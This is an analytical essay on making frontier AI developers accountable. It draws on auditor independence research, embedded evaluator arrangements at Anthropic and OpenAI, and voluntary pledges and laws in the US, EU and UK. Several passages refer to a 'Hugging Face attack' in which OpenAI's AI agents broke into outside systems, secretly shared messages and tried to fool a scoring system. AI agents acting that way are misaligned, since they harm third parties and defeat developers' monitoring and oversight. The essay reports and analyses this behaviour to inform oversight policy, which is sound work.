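Auditors may also hope to work for the company they are auditing. In "Revolving Doors on Wall Street" (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. Before leaving, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to those from other agencies. The researchers found no such inflation in the analysts' ratings of other companies.

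### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best evidence that different rules can make auditors more honest comes from Gujarat, India. The state requires many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Traditionally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested new rules in a two-year experiment, described in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013). They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

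Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a factory could no longer reward a favourable report. In "back-checks" soon after the auditor's visit, independent engineers measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

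Auditors reported that 7% of factories under the old rules broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers' back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some firms audited factories under both the old and new rules during the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The old reports were therefore wrong mainly because of the auditors' incentives, since a firm that lacked the skill to measure pollution would have made errors under both sets of rules.

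The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old rules. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't measure how much each contributed. But there is a good reason to combine them. Suppose a false report would keep a client worth $1 million to the auditor. If back-checks cover one audit in five and catch half the false reports they examine, the auditor has a 10% chance of getting caught. The penalty would then have to exceed $10 million to make lying unprofitable, which is more than many small firms could pay. If the client can't choose or pay the auditor, the auditor gains much less by lying, and a modest penalty may be enough.

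### What carries over to AI

A frontier developer that picks and pays its auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a Gujarati factory did when it picked and paid its own. Developers could instead pay into a shared fund that would choose and pay the auditors.

Random assignment would be harder, because few teams can do the work and their skills differ. A lottery might send experts in model behaviour to inspect the security of a data centre. The fund could instead match auditors to tasks by skill and still get most of the benefit, provided the developer had no say in the choice.

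Someone has to control the fund, and a government might not be neutral. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An auditor independent of developers could still face pressure from politicians who wanted a model approved or blocked.

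Back-checks are the hardest to apply to AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit, but many of the most important questions about AI have no agreed measurement. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Two careful teams could read the same records and honestly disagree about the danger.

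A second team could still check plainer facts, such as whether a monitor was running during a test, whether managers followed the company's release rules, or whether repeating a test gives the published score. Many of the failures before the Hugging Face attack were of this kind. But the second team would need the same access as the first, which makes back-checks more expensive and exposes the developer's secrets to more people.

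Gujarat also had a regulator that could act on the reports. Without one, more honest audits of AI developers may change much less.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

The American energy company Enron shows what can happen when an auditor stands to lose large fees. In 2000, Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and another $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client despite their worries about its accounting. They noted that the fees might eventually reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep the client.

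Enron also had some influence over which auditors it dealt with. Carl Bass, an accounting standards specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting, and after Enron complained, Andersen removed him from advising on the audit. Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked at Andersen. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. The partner in charge must leave the audit after five years, and a firm can be disqualified from auditing a client for a year if one of its auditors takes a senior financial job there. Companies still pay their own auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight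 Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors' work.

Inspecting auditors appears to improve their work. "Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?" (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States by whether American inspectors could examine them, since some countries refused to let the inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a company might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways.

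Inspection hasn't solved the problem, however. In 2023, PCAOB staff found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they examined, usually too little evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The board deliberately looks at riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but the rate among inspected audits was still high two decades after the reform.

Auditors can also try to cheat the inspectors. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Staff then revised the paperwork for some of those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspector of AI auditors would need to keep its choice of cases secret and restrict its staff from taking jobs at the firms they inspect.

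### The fight over what evaluators may publish

AI developers have begun to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access closer to that of its staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in September 2026 and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that embedded evaluators should have "editorial independence".

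Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

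Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that its established evaluators choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms until those firms understand its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally cuts confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

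Developers have reason to guard their training methods, since an evaluator who knows them could save a rival months of work. But Reuters also quotes a person with knowledge of past dealings as saying that the information developers consider vital trade secrets can overlap with the information outsiders need to judge a model's risk. The computing power used in a training run is probably one example, since it reveals both the company's methods and how quickly its models might improve.

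Some of the proposed protections would also make evaluators less independent. An employee might not speak frankly about a manager while a colleague is listening. An evaluator allowed to work at only one developer depends more on that developer's goodwill.

Amodei proposed that Anthropic could withhold security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that a developer that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial, not technical.

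Some details would help people misuse a model, so Chiodo's objection goes too far if it means that developers should never withhold anything. His objection is stronger against letting the developer alone decide which details are too dangerous to publish. A neutral referee with access to the full report could decide whether each proposed cut protects a secret or just hides bad news.

Both critics also worry about evaluators who sit beside the people they assess. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo describes auditors who go to Friday drinks with the staff and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. But Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless as none without someone to explain them. Rotating evaluators every year or so might limit such friendships, but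 it would also remove people who have just learned how the company works.

### METR at Anthropic

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require some redactions.

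This is a clear improvement on METR's earlier terms. On 20 October, METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, done under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any of it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. But a veto makes even uncensored reviews harder to interpret, because readers might never hear about a review that the developer blocked.

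The first results under the new arrangement came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

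Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, since anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should also worry about publishing methods that speed it up. But the redactions mean readers have to take METR's judgement on trust. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an outside expert who might favour a different one can't check the evidence.

METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May it reported that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion in one of its reports about the risks of automated research (METR (2026)). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A completely captured evaluator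 would probably have published neither criticism. But both were fairly mild, and neither required Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

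Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true and explain the conflict of interest, but they don't remove it. Accountants avoid such conflicts more easily because their profession is far larger.

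Money is a separate concern with some of Anthropic's other evaluators. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator. According to an earlier headline linked by Stan, Anthropic is paying the firm and said in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. A large firm like Accenture may not need the fee, but it could still hope for more business.

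### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce evaluates model behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting models' internals. OpenAI can ask for redactions and publication delays, and its protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

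| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research, with six staff | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, with six staff for four months | OpenAI can request redactions; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
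| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, over six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some |

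The terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says Transluce's access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

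That rule could discourage the people with the most to report. An engineer who thinks her manager ignored a warning may not want the company to know she spoke to an evaluator. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce has published unusually clear terms for its work with OpenAI. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

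The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because one of these models was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another, it could tell the committee but not Hugging Face or anyone else at risk.

Goodfire's role differs from that of an auditor who reports to outsiders. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's work may make models safer, but a hospital should not treat it as independent assurance.

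Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of the assessment. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give, and said discussions were continuing. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers think such limited access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

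The dispute became public partly because Apollo had insisted on a right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". It protects readers from mistaking a narrow assessment for a thorough one, but it does not get Apollo the records it wants, and an evaluator that complains too often may not be invited back.

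Anthropic and OpenAI have followed the lessons from Gujarat most in limiting cash payments and least in giving up control. They still choose their evaluators and decide how much access to give them. No routine back-checks by a second team have been announced for either arrangement. These are voluntary pilots, so it would be unfair to expect a finished system, but customers should not yet give the results as much weight as an audit whose terms the developer could not set.

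### Testing the auditors

Researchers could measure how much these conditions matter by planting harmless faults for auditors to find. With help from a few people inside each developer, they might turn off a monitor on a dummy test, remove a signature from a release record, or put a false number in an internal report. The developer would choose some of the audit teams and decide what to redact, as is usual. A central fund would assign and pay the other teams, and a neutral referee would rule on any redactions.

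There are too few frontier developers to compare whole companies, but the researchers could compare the share of planted faults that different audit teams report. If teams chosen by the developer reported 60% and assigned teams reported 90%, about 30 faults in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would need more faults if those in the same audit tended to be found or missed together. States that require audits, as Illinois will from 2028, could make such tests a condition of accreditation.

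The researchers would also track each fault from the auditor's first notes to the published report. A fault missing from the notes would suggest poor access or weak testing. If a fault appeared in the notes but not in the auditor's draft, the auditor had probably become too lenient. If it was in the draft but not in the published report, the developer had removed it.

Existing records could provide some evidence sooner. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will have both versions of Transluce's report, so it could let a neutral reader check whether the redactions changed the overall impression. Researchers could also check, as Cornaggia and colleagues did for credit analysts, whether evaluators who later joined a developer had rated it more favorably than their colleagues did. If the assigned and developer-chosen teams reported the same faults and redactions rarely changed a conclusion,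 the critics' fears about independence would look exaggerated. If the developer-chosen teams found the faults but left them out of their reports, more access would not help much until someone other than the developer chose and paid the auditors.

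## Whether voluntary pledges and laws bind developers

An honest audit protects people only if the developer acts on it. Fixing a fault can be expensive or delay a release, and a developer that welcomes scrutiny one year may resent it the next, when a rival is about to overtake it. A commitment binds a developer only if someone else can enforce it after the developer's interests have changed.

### The White House accord

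On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the accord recommends. The developer monitors its models during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three.

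On paper, this goes further than a review just before release, because it applies while a model is still in training. The board committee could also matter. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that heard directly from the safety team might have taken those warnings more seriously.

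But the accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out, so a hospital couldn't tell whether its developer had kept the promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord doesn't rule out later laws, and Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

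Anthropic and OpenAI brought in embedded evaluators over the next two months, but both had promised this before they signed the accord. A better test would be whether, because of the accord, a company that had made no such promise hires an outside auditor and gives it real access.

The same administration had already shown that it could restrain developers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Both companies complied, although they lost sales. But the government acted with few published rules. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the voluntary framework that federal officials use to review frontier models (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release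 of WH AI Framework* (2026)). When the criteria are secret, customers learn little from a model passing review, and a developer can't easily show that officials treated it unfairly.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known case of a company changing a safety pledge. The first version, from September 2023, was based on "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that this implied pausing development if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a third version without that commitment.

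Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of its rivals from a stricter list it recommends for the whole industry.

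In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone.

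Williams and Freund note that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any pledge has this problem if the company that made it also decides when it applies.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams. The second is when every competitor that has or nearly has such a model can show strong safety measures, and Anthropic's are weaker. The policy includes no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners would probably be greatest.

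The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought, because from the second version on, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund disliked the February change at first but came to view it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They also value two additions, a public list of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. But the goals aren't binding, outside review of the reports is compulsory only in narrow circumstances, and Anthropic largely judges its own progress. Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking an explicit promise to pause would have attracted far more attention.

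The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions after February's, so customers who rely on the policy have to keep rereading it. A promise that the company can rewrite every few weeks offers little protection if the company changes its mind, though frequent revision isn't necessarily bad, because the models change quickly too.

Anthropic's explanation for dropping the pledge also supports regulation. If each developer would slow down only when the others did, a rule covering all of them could get them to slow down together, which a single company's promise could not do. The policy recommends that third parties govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund reply that, by this logic, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for such rules.

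In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and control the pace of development at the frontier. The essay also revealed that Anthropic was delaying its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company put off the first stage of training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. No incident had prompted the decision.

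This is evidence that a company can slow down without being forced to. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's competitors did not have to do anything, and Anthropic itself set the standard, judged whether it had met it, and could have resumed training whenever it liked.

### The European law

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the main frontier AI laws that gives companies building on a model a right to information about it. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to give these companies documentation on what the model can and can't do and on its training data, including the data's type and source. In the running example, the developer would have to give this documentation to the software company that sells the AI scribe, but to the hospital only if the hospital had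 built the scribe itself. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content and keep a fuller technical file for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

The Act places extra duties on developers of models it treats as posing "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk, which includes the leading models. Developers must try to make these models misbehave in tests, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

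For the first year, the Commission could not punish developers for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

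### The American state laws

California's SB 53, which Morrison Foerster (2025) calls a new baseline for transparency, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it. The law makes a company's own promises legally binding, but only while they remain in its framework. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer make material changes to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

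A developer could therefore drop a promise to pause and stay within the law. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document for its legal obligations, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically violate SB 53. But the law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company would take a legal risk by claiming to follow a policy it had quietly abandoned.

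New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. The main practical difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. Illinois also adopted the 72-hour limit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard, because developers are unlikely to run their most advanced models differently in each state.

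The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the Act and to assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

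The rules on auditor independence are better than nothing, but weaker than those that worked in Gujarat. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before its final passage, bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The bill gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking.

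The auditor would also mostly check the developer against the developer's own framework. A Massachusetts proposal would address this by letting outside organisations evaluate a model's dangers every 120 days, using the organisations' own guidelines, and publish the findings. The state still could not halt development. By late August, the proposal had passed the state Senate but not the House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation's Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026).

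| Law | Who enforces it | What customers or the public can see | What normally goes only to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Documentation for companies that build on a model; a public summary of training content | The full technical file; reports of serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | The developer's framework; a report on each new model, with a summary of its catastrophic risks | Incident reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
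| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | The developer's framework | Incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | State attorney general | Much the same as in California, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 | Incident reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use |

A hospital can learn a little from the public column. The Californian report on a new model must list its release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. The risk summaries cover only catastrophes, so the hospital would not learn from them how often the model leaves an allergy out of a note. Developers confidentially send officials the information most relevant to harm inside the developer, such as the summaries of risks from internal use. This protects secrets, but customers have to trust the officials to read the summaries and act.

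### What developers have to report

California's law requires developers to report only four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is tampering with a model or stealing it, if this leads to death or injury. The second is loss of control of a model with the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Illinois bill uses the same definitions.

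OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and the reported damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. A lawyer for the state might argue that the agents deceived their developer by secretly sharing messages and trying to fool a scoring system. OpenAI's lawyers might answer that the agents hid little, because they wrote their plans in reasoning that the company could have read. If a developer can reasonably conclude that an attack on another company isn't reportable, officials will miss many of the warnings they need to prevent something worse.

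Both laws also protect employees who report dangers, which could help officials learn what a developer has not disclosed. A safety researcher whose manager ignored a warning can go to the attorney general, and the company cannot legally punish her for it. But the Illinois bill protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed AI agents plotting on a message board might not be covered.

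### How much a violation costs

In Illinois, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Penalties in California also reach $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in $1 million in about ten minutes. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

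Suppose this developer could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a safety step and releasing a model early, and that regulators had a one in ten chance of finding out.

| | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 10% chance of detection | Expected gain from skipping the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $0.1 million | $99.9 million |
| EU | $1,500 million | $150 million | −$50 million |

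A company that cared only about money would break the Illinois rule but follow the European one. Even if it were certain to pay the Illinois fine, it would still gain $99 million, so better detection wouldn't change its decision there. The Illinois law therefore depends heavily on publicity. An audit report that describes a serious violation could drive away customers, staff and investors, and help people who sue the developer. But the developer may redact the published copy to protect trade secrets or security, and the fine for hiding too much is also small.

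The European calculation assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum fine, which regulators seldom do. At a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would be $15 million, and a developer would save money by skipping the step in Europe too. The Commission's power to take a model off the market may worry developers more than the fine.

### Overseeing suppliers directly in the UK

British financial regulators have long held each bank responsible for managing its suppliers, which is roughly what supporters of internal governance recommend. But in 2023, Parliament also gave the regulators powers over "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it.

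The reason is shared dependence, which the Mills Review raised as a problem with AI. Suppose 40 banks use one cloud company, and each has a sensible plan to switch to the same second company if the first fails. If it does fail, all 40 will try to switch at once, and the second company may not have room for them. No bank can see this problem in its own records. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) cites the example of a major cloud outage in October 2025 that affected numerous financial firms.

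The Treasury designated the first four suppliers as critical third parties in July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists them as the companies through which Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle serve the UK or the wider region. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them jointly. The suppliers must manage risks to their critical services, including risks from cyberattacks, technical changes and their own suppliers, and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident. A supplier that breaks the rules can face public censure, conditions on its services or a ban on serving financial firms.

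A ban would be very hard to use, because cutting off a supplier that thousands of firms depend on could cause the disruption the regime is meant to prevent. Regulators would probably rely on conditions and public criticism instead. Morrison Foerster notes that regulators have promised a "proportionate" approach without making clear what this means in practice.

The powers also cover only the resilience of the services these suppliers provide to UK financial firms. In a letter quoted by HSF Kramer (2026), the Treasury wrote that designation implies no judgement on the "quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services. Banks remain responsible for checking those.

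None of the four is on the list as a developer of AI models. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury has so far chosen only cloud and technology companies, and intends to keep the list short. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, said after the announcement that "there may come a time" to consider specific AI firms. From March 2027, financial firms will have to submit registers of their important suppliers. Regulators should then be able to see how many firms depend on the same developer.

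If OpenAI or Anthropic joined the list, regulators could ask how it planned to keep its service running and how it managed changes to its models. That would help a bank whose fraud checks might fail if a developer suddenly withdrew a model. It would do much less for a company like Hugging Face, because resilience rules protect the users of a service, and the break-in did not interrupt OpenAI's service. The regime is still useful evidence about internal governance, because regulators with decades of experience making firms answer for their suppliers decided that this wasn't enough for suppliers that many firms share.

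### A hiring law that few employers visibly followed

The laws on frontier AI are too new to have much of a record, but since 2023 New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of AI tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

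In "Null Compliance" (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. A company whose recruiters glance at the software's ranking before choosing might conclude that it needs no audit. Because the company doesn't have to publish that conclusion, outsiders can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

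The city did little to check for violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the law was enforced. The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Job applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, and the city's hotline misdirected most of the auditors' test calls. The department also examined 32 companies itself and found one breaking the rules. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

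Frontier AI laws should avoid some of these problems. Only a handful of large developers exist, so officials can identify them without waiting for a complaint. Thresholds based on computing power and revenue also leave less room for argument about who is covered. Illinois can charge developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law, so enforcement needn't depend entirely on the state budget.

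But a developer decides for itself whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, much as an employer in New York City decides whether its software counts as a hiring tool. If the developer decides that an event doesn't count, the attorney general may never hear about it. The state will also need staff who can read a technical report and recognise what is missing. The city's experience suggests that legislators should check whether the state has such staff before they take a lack of reported violations as evidence that developers are behaving well.

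### The first tests in court and in Brussels

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Unlike a customer, a court can make executives testify under oath and order the company to hand over internal messages. If California wins, other developers will have a much clearer idea of the legal consequences of careless internal testing.

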